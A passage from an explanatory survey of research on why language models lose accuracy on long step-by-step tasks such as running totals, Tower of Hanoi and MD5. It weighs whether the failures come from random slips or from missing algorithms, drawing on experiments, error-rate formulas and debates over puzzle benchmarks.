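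*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a related effect. Accuracy dropped by 10–42% after models had seen one earlier mistake in the conversation, and by 24–62% after five. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small models that write code. Showing a model its own failed program lowered its score by 6.1 percentage points, while showing it correct solutions to other tasks didn't lower it. The harm had faded in a model with seven billion weights. The failed program was also an attempt at the same task, so the model may have stuck to its first idea, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of errors.

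Reasoning models did much better on the running total. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. They also noticed that the models did not refer back to their old totals while thinking. The models presumably had to add up all the values again, so they may avoid self-conditioning by redoing the task rather than by becoming more reliable. Removing old turns from the conversation also helped a Gemma 3 model that did not think before answering.

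Telling models to check their previous total was less effective. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but their accuracy fell more sharply once the checks had used up the space available for text. The Qwen3 models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### How far thinking models get

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of V3, could handle over 100. The leading models of mid-2025 differed widely:

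| Model | Longest list with at least 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

The seemingly large gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet corresponds to roughly one fatal error in 10,000 steps versus one in 2,000. Both models had clearly learned how to add a number to a total.

One weakness of this test is that a model can add a list in any order, or in groups, so it doesn't have to do the steps in sequence. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which need several multiplications and additions per step. No model could multiply even two matrices without written working, and thinking helped a great deal, as it had with addition.

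Newer leading models also had trouble with long problems whose individual steps were within their reach. *LongCoT* is a benchmark of 2,500 such problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. At its release, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. But these scores reflect planning as well as execution, because a solver has to find a way through many interdependent steps.

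### Following written instructions

A running total involves one rule applied over and over. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used longer instructions in which each step can differ from the last. One of their procedures takes two numbers, S1 and S2, and continues:

- S3 = S1 + S2
- S4 = S3 − S2
- S5 = S4 / S2
- S6 = S5 × S3
- S7 = S6 − S4

If the inputs are 6 and 3, the values are 9, 6, 2, 18 and 12, and the model should return 12. The researchers gave 55,000 such problems to 15 open models with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion weights. On average, the models' first answer was correct 63% of the time for five-step procedures and 20% for 95-step procedures. When steps could use values from as far as seven steps back, accuracy fell by a further 23.85 percentage points on average.

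As the instructions grew from five to 95 steps, the share of replies with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points, so missing answers rather than wrong sums could account for up to a little over half of the total decline. Models also wrote out fewer steps than the instructions contained. For one seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of replies with the right number of steps dropped by 57 points. Panda and colleagues counted steps by searching for labels such as "Step 12", so they may have missed steps written in another form, but that would not easily explain why the shortfall grew with length.

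A trace that stops early fits the slips view less well than a miscalculated value does. The model may have lost its place, which would be a slip. But if it tends to stop early when the instructions are long, the error is systematic, and trying again won't reliably remove it.

The size of the numbers explains part of the overall decline. Repeated multiplication produced results beyond 10¹⁹⁰, and accuracy was about 35 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. Panda and colleagues found that the size of the final answer did not explain the whole pattern, but they do not claim to have identified the cause. They did not test the leading commercial models.

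Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran a similar experiment in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* and came to the opposite conclusion from Sinha and colleagues. They asked models to follow a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk." The prompt listed every rule, but accuracy still fell over many turns. The researchers inferred that models can imitate a procedure for a short stretch but have no stable mechanism for carrying it out.

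Samiei and colleagues' most informative result comes from comparing two machines with 80 rules each. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still fully accurate on a machine with 40 states and two actions, but its accuracy had dropped to about 50% on one with two states and 40 actions. The two-state machine leaves less to remember, but the model has to pick the right rule from 40 that look almost the same. They therefore attribute the errors to trouble finding the rule rather than remembering the state.

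The two camps largely agree on the facts but disagree about how reliable a model must be before it counts as having a procedure. That disagreement is partly about words. But researchers can measure whether the errors are scattered or recur at the same steps, because repeated attempts cancel out scattered errors but not recurring ones.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used repeated attempts to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For each move, an outside program made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training. Each call contained the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed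 to the next call.

For every move, the program collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of all others. Suppose that each reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies agree, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

| Chance that one reply is right | Right answer wins with a lead of 3 | Right answer wins with a lead of 10 |
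|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | All but about once in a billion | Practically always |
| 90% | 99.9% | Practically always |
| 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 40% | 23% | 2% |

Voting turns a good model into an almost perfect one, provided that replies are independent and more often right than wrong.

The program also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in a thousand short replies contained an error, but beyond roughly 700 tokens the rate rose to about one in ten as the model's reasoning became confused. With these safeguards, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

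Two results support the slips view. The error rate per move hardly changed as the researchers added discs, so the puzzle's size alone did not hinder the model when it handled each move separately. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. However, the errors were somewhat concentrated, since a few moves needed many more votes than the rest, and one took 18 rounds.

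Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where taking the majority answer from a Gemma 3 model improved accuracy only slightly.

### Steps that voting cannot fix

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, n red checkers and n blue ones stand in a row with an empty cell between the groups, and the player has to swap the groups. A checker can slide into the empty cell or jump into it over one checker of the other colour, but it cannot move backwards. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 195 for n = 13, far fewer than a million.

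The prompt again supplied the strategy. With one call per move and a required lead of three votes, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13. It was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On those moves, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, as the bottom row of the voting table shows. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with larger puzzles. In 100 attempts at one of its hardest moves, it produced only two different boards, one of them 78 times.

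The models usually chose the right move but wrote down the resulting board incorrectly. o4-mini typically omitted one checker from a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 typically added one to a long row of blue ones. Pushkin and Abbé link these errors to a known weakness of transformers at copying long runs of identical symbols. The problem does not arise in the Tower of Hanoi, where every disc has its own number. They suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they did not test this.

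The slips depend on how the board looks and recur at the same places, so they are not random. The hard moves also differ from model to model, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzle alone.

Yet the models could often get a hard move right if they started a move or two earlier. On its hardest move at n = 15, GPT-5.2 succeeded half the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's proposed method, uses these earlier starts. When repeated one-move replies disagree, the program prompts the model for runs of eight moves from the current position and the one before it, discards any that contradict moves already made, and chooses the next move by vote. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 13, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% at n = 17.

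So a model may still be able to do a step that it consistently gets wrong in isolation. This supports the slips view, but if researchers count a success from any starting point as proof of competence and every failure as a slip, almost no result could disprove it. LEAD avoids this problem partly because it works without being given the right answers in advance.

### Leaving the calculation to a computer

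In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) separated knowing a procedure from carrying it out by letting models write programs. Their task uses a hidden formula with many terms. Each term equals 1 only if three particular bits and its own switch are all 1, and the formula outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. Given the terms discovered so far and 32 rows of bits with their outputs, the model has to find the three bits in the next term.

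To do this, it can calculate the known terms for each row, remove their effect from the output, and look for three bits that explain what is left. The method stays the same however many terms are known, but the amount of calculation grows. There are 220 possible answers, so a guess succeeds less than 0.5% of the time. Koplow and colleagues tested two leading models, Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code:

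| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

With 255 known terms, about half are switched on in any given row, so the 32 rows require roughly 4,000 checks. If Opus got one check in 500 wrong and any mistake made the final answer wrong, it would succeed about 62% of the time with 15 known terms, 2% with 127 and almost never with 255. These rates are close to its actual results without code. A constant, low rate of slips could therefore explain the steep drop in accuracy, although the rough match doesn't rule out other causes, such as Opus abandoning the procedure and guessing.

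Koplow and colleagues also tested whether models benefit from running a program or only from having worked one out. Two small Qwen3 models first solved a step with 31 known terms by writing and running code. The program and its output stayed in the conversation, but the models could no longer run code and had to work out the next step by hand. Even with their own correct program to follow, their accuracy was 0.2% and 0.4%, no better than guessing, and three chances to revise the answer did not help.

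This is the clearest case of models knowing a procedure without reliably carrying it out. They showed that knowledge by expressing the procedure as a program, which the computer then ran. Their results without code provide no evidence that the models could reliably follow the same procedure in their own written steps.

### Whose procedure is it?

A critic can raise a similar doubt about the million moves. In the experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini handled the individual moves, which are like the small cases in column addition. The outside program ran the loop, passed on the position of the discs and selected which replies to accept, and the strategy came from the prompt. On this account, the model had learned the small cases, but carrying out the algorithm took the model and the program together.

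Defenders reasonably reply that people also need paper for long calculations, and the knowledge of arithmetic is still theirs. The outside program contained no strategy for choosing moves, and voting can only select an answer that the model has given. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the strategy supplied in the prompt was also the one that models most often proposed when the prompt did not include any. In the experiments with code, the models wrote the programs themselves.

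The outside program is only partly comparable to paper. Paper stores intermediate results, but the person using it still decides what to do next and when to stop. Much of the difficulty of a long procedure is keeping track of where you are, and the program did this for the model. A fairer test would have the model keep track itself.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on MD5, an algorithm that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint. MD5 updates four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds, and a single wrong digit along the way makes the result wrong. The model received written instructions and tools that performed the individual operations exactly. It had to call the tools 196 times in the right order and carry the four numbers from one call to the next, without an outside program telling it which round came next.

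On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of these were correct. Another 71 sessions produced none, although some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. The success rate was 62% of completed runs but only 20% of all sessions. The 21 successes show that a model can sometimes keep its place through nearly 200 dependent steps. Pai and Xian also replaced the exact tools with more copies of the model, which did the arithmetic and voted on each result. The combined system could still compute fingerprints, and its failures came overwhelmingly from the copy tracking the four numbers.

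In the MD5 task, runs usually broke down within the first 12 to 24 calls when the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. In the running-total task, by contrast, removing old turns improved accuracy. The tasks may differ because each new total depends only on the previous one, so older turns mostly supplied mistakes to imitate, while the MD5 model needed its earlier reasoning to keep track of its place.

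Most of the failures in completed runs look like slips. The most common was putting one of the four numbers in the wrong place when passing them on. But in seven long runs, all unsuccessful, the model went straight from round 39 to round 48. MD5's rounds come in four blocks of 16, and the skipped rounds are exactly the second half of the third block. A couple of runs also left out the second half of the second block. Carelessness would cause skips at any point, so Pai and Xian treat this as a habit of the particular model, which seems to end a block halfway through.

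## What falling accuracy on harder problems can show

Pai and Xian could see where their MD5 runs went wrong because they had a record of every call. Most studies report less, often only the share of problems that a model solves at each size. That share usually falls as problems grow. Rare errors in carrying out the right algorithm can make accuracy drop as steeply as the lack of a general method would, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model never learned one.

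### How rare slips produce a collapse

Imagine an agent that carries out each step correctly with probability p. Its slips are independent of one another, and a single slip ruins the answer. It gets one step right with probability p, two with probability p × p, and n with probability pⁿ. To find how long a problem can be before the success rate drops to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

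n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues define an agent's horizon length as the number of steps in problems that it solves half the time. With a step accuracy of 99.9%, the horizon is 693 steps. At 99.99%, it is ten times longer.

The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves with d discs, which gives these success rates:

| Discs | Moves | Step accuracy 99% | Step accuracy 99.9% | Step accuracy 99.99% |
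|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 11 | 2,047 | practically 0 | 13% | 81% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the success rate. An agent that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves most puzzles with eight discs but almost none with twelve, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. Cutting its error rate by 90% lets it handle only about three more discs at the same success rate.

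A collapse in accuracy therefore can't show by itself that the algorithm is missing. The arithmetic doesn't show that the algorithm is present either, because a system that strings together stored fragments with 99.9% reliability would produce the same numbers. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration. It assumes that step accuracy stays constant, which was not the case in their experiments, and that models never correct their own errors.

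### The two propositions in *Faith and Fate*

Dziri and colleagues proved two versions of this result for many-step problems. One covers calculations whose parts don't depend on each other. Multiplying a long number by an n-digit number, for example, takes n separate products, one for each digit, which the solver then adds up. Let each product go wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and let the final addition always be correct. All the products are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Wrong products can still give the right total if their errors happen to cancel, and the proposition assumes that this happens with a probability of less than some small number c. The chance of a right answer is then below

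(1 − ε)ⁿ + c × (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

As n grows, this limit falls exponentially toward c. In multiplication, errors also become less likely to cancel as n grows, so accuracy goes to zero.

The other proposition covers chains, in which each step works on the result of the one before, as when a carry passes from column to column. Here ε is the chance of an error when the input is right, and c is the highest chance that a step produces the right result from a wrong input. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

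sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers a calculation that was right and stays right, and the second covers one that was wrong and recovers. Over many steps, the upper limit on accuracy approaches c / (c + ε), which is close to zero if recovery is much rarer than error.

Dziri and colleagues argue that recovery from an error is rare because a step with a wrong input can produce the right output only by chance. That is reasonable for a model that never rechecks its work, but reasoning models can reread and redo theirs. If a model makes an error once in 1,000 steps and has a 10% chance of repairing it at each later step, the chance that its final result is correct levels off at 0.1 / 0.101, or about 99%, as the problem gets longer. Such repairs help only when the final result is all that counts, and not when, for example, a checker rejects a puzzle solution at its first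 illegal move.

Whether errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose that a model performs 99.99% of steps correctly on half of all problems, and 99% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99.495%. If every step had that same chance of being correct, independently of the others, the model would solve 0.6% of problems with 1,023 steps. Instead it solves about 45%, nearly all of them in the easier half. Real errors do cluster, as in Pushkin and Abbé's tests on Checkers Jumping, where models failed mostly at the same few positions.

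Even where the assumptions hold, the propositions don't favour the pattern-matching view. Dziri and colleagues point out that the propositions apply to any system that performs the steps well but imperfectly, so they also apply to a person who knows long multiplication but makes occasional mistakes.

### Small errors that build up

The formula pⁿ treats each step as either right or wrong. Raju and Netrapalli consider what might happen inside the network before it makes a mistake. At each step, the network computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and outputs the token whose own vector is closest to it. They compare the computed vector with that of an imaginary network that never makes mistakes. If the two differ only slightly, the right token is still the closest, but once the difference passes a threshold, the model outputs a wrong token.

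They trace the deviation to attention. Each step of a long addition needs only two digits and a carry, but attention heads may also pick up a little information from all the other digits. The longer the problem, the more of this stray information there is. If the stray contributions were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the typical deviation would grow with the square root of the length. If they push in the same direction, it grows in proportion to the length, which is what the formula assumes. With the further assumption that deviations follow a bell curve, the accuracy a on a problem of length L is

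a = γ(q/2, q/(2rL²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete form. The right-hand side is the probability that the squares of q random draws from a standard bell curve add up to less than q/(rL²). For q = 2 it simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rL²)). The two adjustable numbers are r, which measures the noise per token relative to the threshold, and q, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly compete with the right one.

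For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli estimated r = 0.000075 and q = 3.0. With these values, the formula gives a success rate of 50% at 130 moves. The table compares it with independent slips at a rate chosen to give the same halfway point:

| Moves | Independent slips | Accumulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88% | practically 100% |
| 50 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 59% | 74% |
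| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 34% | 20% |
| 300 | 20% | 7% |

Accumulated errors barely affect accuracy on short problems but reduce it quickly as problems get longer. A model could therefore follow an algorithm, show no obvious drop in accuracy on problems with dozens of steps, and still appear to fail suddenly on longer ones.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each problem size. The tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of multiplications and additions, the dynamic programming problem from *Faith and Fate*, the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication, binary addition, and ordinary addition with and without a prescribed method. The formula matched the results closely for nearly every combination of task and model. They report that pⁿ fits poorly. Their explanation is that a network uses the same attention weights throughout its answer, so an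 error in how it handles an early token can affect many later steps.

The prompts for two of the tasks gave the models a plan. The dynamic programming prompt included the procedure in pseudocode, and the Tower of Hanoi prompt gave a rule for choosing the disc from the move number in binary. For example, move 12 is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The discs also had shuffled labels, which made a memorized solution less useful. Accuracy still collapsed, as it had when Apple researchers tested models on the Tower of Hanoi. A missing plan therefore can't be the only cause, though a model may fail to follow the plan for reasons other than noise in its attention.

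Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the three models on most tasks, did not follow the curve at all on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would produce erratic errors. When they gave it a digit-by-digit procedure in a prompt that avoided the word "addition", its accuracy followed the curve. This is indirect evidence that a model may have several partial methods for addition instead of one algorithm. However, the fitted value of q was 0.56, and a value of about half a competing token is hard to interpret.

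A good fit also doesn't identify the cause. A formula with two adjustable numbers can match many smooth declines, and nobody measured attention in these models. Assuming that the stray contributions are unrelated and partly cancel fits the data equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli assumed proportional growth instead because its values of q are easier to interpret.

Their last experiment tests the attention account more directly. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite both numbers in a multiplication as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, and then to multiply the polynomials. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than Pro was with the usual one. This supports the attention account, because labels should help attention find the right digit. But the new prompt also prescribed a different procedure with smaller steps, which could have helped even if attention wasn't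 the problem.

### What each view predicts

The four views lead to different expectations about how accuracy changes with size, and about what affects accuracy among problems of the same size:

| View | As problems grow | At a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Stored patterns | High accuracy in the training range, then a break at its edge | Common fragments help |
| Narrow rules of thumb | A drop where the rules stop applying, or a slow decline if they work in every column | Awkward inputs hurt, such as long chains of carries |
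| A learned algorithm | No decline until the model runs out of layers or space | Little variation |
| A known procedure with slips | A decline that depends on the number of steps, wherever the training range ends | Extra or error-prone steps hurt |

A sharp drop in accuracy at the edge of the training range is the most informative of these patterns. GPT-3 was nearly perfect on scratchpad multiplications of up to three digits by two and failed on larger ones. A three-by-two multiplication needs six one-digit products, and a three-by-three needs nine. If independent errors at a constant rate per product left 99% of the three-by-two problems correct, they would leave about 98.5% of the three-by-three problems correct, so such errors can't explain GPT-3's drop. Stored fragments can explain it, but so can a learned procedure that works only for the digit positions in the training examples.

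Smooth declines are much harder to interpret. Ordinary text probably contains fewer worked sums as the numbers get longer, so a system that relies on stored patterns might also get worse gradually. Averaging can also hide abrupt failures, because if seven models each fail suddenly at a different problem size, their average accuracy declines gradually. For commercial models, the limits of the training range aren't public.

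If slips are independent, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate. A model that solves 90% of problems with 100 steps should solve 81% with 200 and 66% with 400. If the results differ, a defender of the slips view can appeal to clustered errors, accumulated noise or self-correction, which together can explain almost any curve. A fairer test would measure accuracy on single steps taken from long problems and use it to predict the whole curve in advance. For example, a model that gets 99.9% of isolated Tower of Hanoi moves right should solve the ten-disc puzzle 36% of the time if its slips are independent. If it never does, independent slips are not the whole explanation.

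A curve of accuracy against problem size can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because that requires comparing common and rare problems of equal difficulty.

### Opposite readings of similar declines

Dziri and colleagues took falling accuracy as a sign that models had not learned to combine steps, while Sinha and colleagues attributed such declines to errors of execution. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, instead treated a gradual decline as evidence that models can genuinely reason about constraints. They tested seven open models on N-Queens, a puzzle of placing N queens on an N × N chessboard so that none attacks another. With a prompt that included the rules and worked examples, average accuracy fell from 97.7% on the 4 × 4 board to 79.4% on the 12 × 12 board. The researchers fitted an exponential curve in which accuracy falls by about 2.7% each time N increases by one, and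 they saw no sudden failure at any size.

Independent slips would produce an exponential decline, so the curve is compatible with that conclusion. But the task gives it little support, because the models only had to place the last queen, with the other N − 1 already on the board. Queens that don't attack each other all stand in different columns, so the last one must go in the only empty column. A model can find that column by looking for the missing number in a list, without checking any diagonals.

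Whether a decline in accuracy looks gradual also depends on how quickly the work grows. In N-Queens, each increase in N adds one queen to check, while in the Tower of Hanoi, each added disc doubles the number of moves. An agent that made errors at the same rate per step in both puzzles would therefore decline gradually on N-Queens and collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Under the standard that Xu and colleagues use, it would count as reasoning only on N-Queens.

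Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, take a more pessimistic view of another decline in accuracy, inferring that the models' reasoning is fragile. Their benchmark, ChomskyBench, has 115 tasks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Many of the tasks ask a model to simulate a simple abstract machine and report its final state and the number of steps. Accuracy dropped sharply as the input strings got longer.

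Yet Dong and colleagues conclude from the models' errors that models understand the rules but fail to carry them out step by step. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 grade the wrong answers of seven models on a scale from 1 to 5. The models scored between 3.65 and 4.38 for understanding the terminology, but only between 2.96 and 3.98 for applying the machine's rules. These grades are weak evidence because a language model assigned them, particularly as DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of the seven models.

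Repeated attempts give a less favourable picture of DeepSeek-V3.1's errors. In 32 tries at each task, it found the right answer at least once on 39% of the tasks, but its most common answer was right on only 17%. If its mistakes were random slips, the wrong answers should usually differ from one another, and the right answer should be the most common one more often.

### What makes a problem hard for a model

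All these curves depend on a measure of difficulty, and the number of discs, digits or queens measures it only roughly. A problem can be hard because its solution is long, because each step depends on many earlier ones, or because the solver has to search through alternatives. These often increase together, but Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* that they don't always. A long string of identical letters may be trivial to process, while a short logic puzzle can take many inferences.

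Samiei and colleagues propose testing models on problems whose simplest solution is more complex than that of any training problem. For example, a model that finds paths through networks could be given networks no larger than those in its training but with longer shortest paths. This would separate the effect of more steps from the effect of longer input. The test requires knowing what was in the training data. No general method can find the simplest solution to every problem, so they suggest stand-ins such as the number of reasoning steps.

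Dong and colleagues measure difficulty by the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies formal languages by the memory a machine needs to recognize them. A regular language needs only a fixed amount. A context-free language needs a stack, for instance to check that a run of a's is followed by the same number of b's. If the language is deterministic, a machine can recognize it without ever having a choice of moves, while a nondeterministic one may require such choices. A context-sensitive language may need memory proportional to the length of the input, and a recursively enumerable one may need an unlimited amount.

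The researchers report that performance strictly follows this order, with a cliff between context-free and context-sensitive languages. Their accuracy figures are less tidy:

| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Nondeterministic context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33% | 21% | 29% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 7% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
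| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 21% | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6% | 18% | 22% | 9% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy drops sharply on the harder classes, but GPT-5 did better on the two hardest classes than on either context-free class, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst on the easiest. Each class has only 15 to 29 tasks, so a single task can move a score by three to seven percentage points. The class also describes a whole language, so an individual problem from a harder class can be easier than one from an easier class. Checking that aabbcc has equal numbers of each letter takes a moment, although its language is context-sensitive, while following a simple machine with fixed memory through a thousand symbols takes a thousand steps.

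Computer scientists more often rank problems by how the running time of the best known method grows with the input. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, found that this ranking poorly predicts which problems are hard for language models. They gave five open models 12 tasks on lists of 10 to 100 items, cut off each model's reasoning at various points up to 16,000 tokens, and asked for an answer each time. They counted a task as harder if the model needed more tokens to reach high accuracy. On lists of 80 items, one model needed more tokens to get half its answers right in sorting than in subset sum, which asks for numbers from a list that add up to a target. Known methods can sort any list quickly, but no known method solves every subset-sum problem quickly. That difference concerns the worst cases, however, and many ordinary lists contain a combination that is easy to find.

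The length of the required answer predicted difficulty better than running time did. Sorting 80 numbers requires writing all 80, while finding four numbers with a given sum requires writing only four. Wu and colleagues tried to reproduce each model's difficulty ranking from a weighted mix of answer length, working memory and running time. The best mix gave answer length a weight of 0.48 to 0.58 and running time at most 0.20. This fits the view that models fail through slips, since every item a model writes is another chance for an error. With only 12 tasks, the weights are rough, and the 16,000-token limit may itself lower accuracy on tasks with long answers.

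On 200 DeepMath mathematics problems, the models agreed moderately with one another about which were hard, with average rank correlations of about 0.5. Their rankings were almost unrelated to the collection's difficulty labels (correlations of −0.11 to 0.00). Wu and colleagues describe the labels as human annotations in places, but GPT-4o assigned them, using guidelines meant to approximate how hard people find a problem. The result suggests that ratings of this kind are a poor measure of difficulty to plot a model's accuracy against. It doesn't directly show that answer length would be a better measure for these problems, because Wu and colleagues tested answer length only on the 12 list tasks.

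## The dispute over puzzles that reasoning models stop solving

The best-known argument about what a collapse in accuracy shows began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by six researchers at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They found that reasoning models solved small versions of four puzzles but failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size, and concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the solutions to others were too long to write out. The Apple team answered these objections in a revised version published in November 2025, and the figures below come from that version.

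### Four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles because results on mathematics problems were hard to interpret. On MATH-500, a standard collection, ordinary models could match reasoning models if both were allowed the same number of tokens. Reasoning models did better on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 edition. The lead may have grown because reasoning helps more on harder problems, or because the older problems had leaked into the training data. People scored higher on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, which makes a leak more plausible. With a puzzle, researchers can raise the difficulty by changing one number, and a simulator can check every move.

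Two of the puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, whose thinking is hidden. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, usually with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The model had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

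Twenty-five attempts are enough to show a steep drop, but they can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a low one. A model that solves a puzzle one time in nine would fail all 25 attempts about 5% of the time.

### Where the models stopped

On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both kinds fell to zero:

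| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Approximate point of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ᴺ − 1 | 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to N | 30 blocks |

The length of the solution doesn't predict which puzzle is harder for a model. Claude solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the training data may have contained few of them. This is a guess, since they had no access to that data.

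In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, while in River Crossing the solver has to search for a plan. The Apple team replies that there are far fewer 11-move sequences to search in River Crossing than 255-move sequences in the Tower of Hanoi. That comparison would matter for a solver that tried moves blindly, but a model that knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi does not have to search.

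The reasoning models wrote more thinking text as the puzzles grew. The most surprising result was that they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they were mostly far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues also checked the candidate solutions in Claude's thinking. On small puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and then explored wrong ones. In one example, it solved the two-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes three moves, and then went over the same solution six more times. On medium-sized puzzles, the wrong candidates mostly came first. On large ones, Claude never reached a correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one.

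### An algorithm in the prompt

The Apple team then gave the models the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in pseudocode, a plain outline of a program. To move a stack, you move everything except the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, and move the rest on top of it. You move the smaller stacks the same way. The researchers expected this to make the puzzle much easier, because following a procedure should take less computation than discovering one. But accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

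In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the scientist and author Gary Marcus quotes a message from Mirzadeh about this experiment. Mirzadeh accepts that people have limits too, but says the models' process "is not logical and intelligent", judging by their thinking text and their failure to benefit from the algorithm.

A simpler explanation is that the models already knew the algorithm. In the two-disc example, Claude recited the same three-part procedure even though the prompt did not supply it. If the difficulty lies in carrying out the algorithm, supplying it again would not help. The models Raju and Netrapalli tested also collapsed when the prompt gave them a rule for every move.

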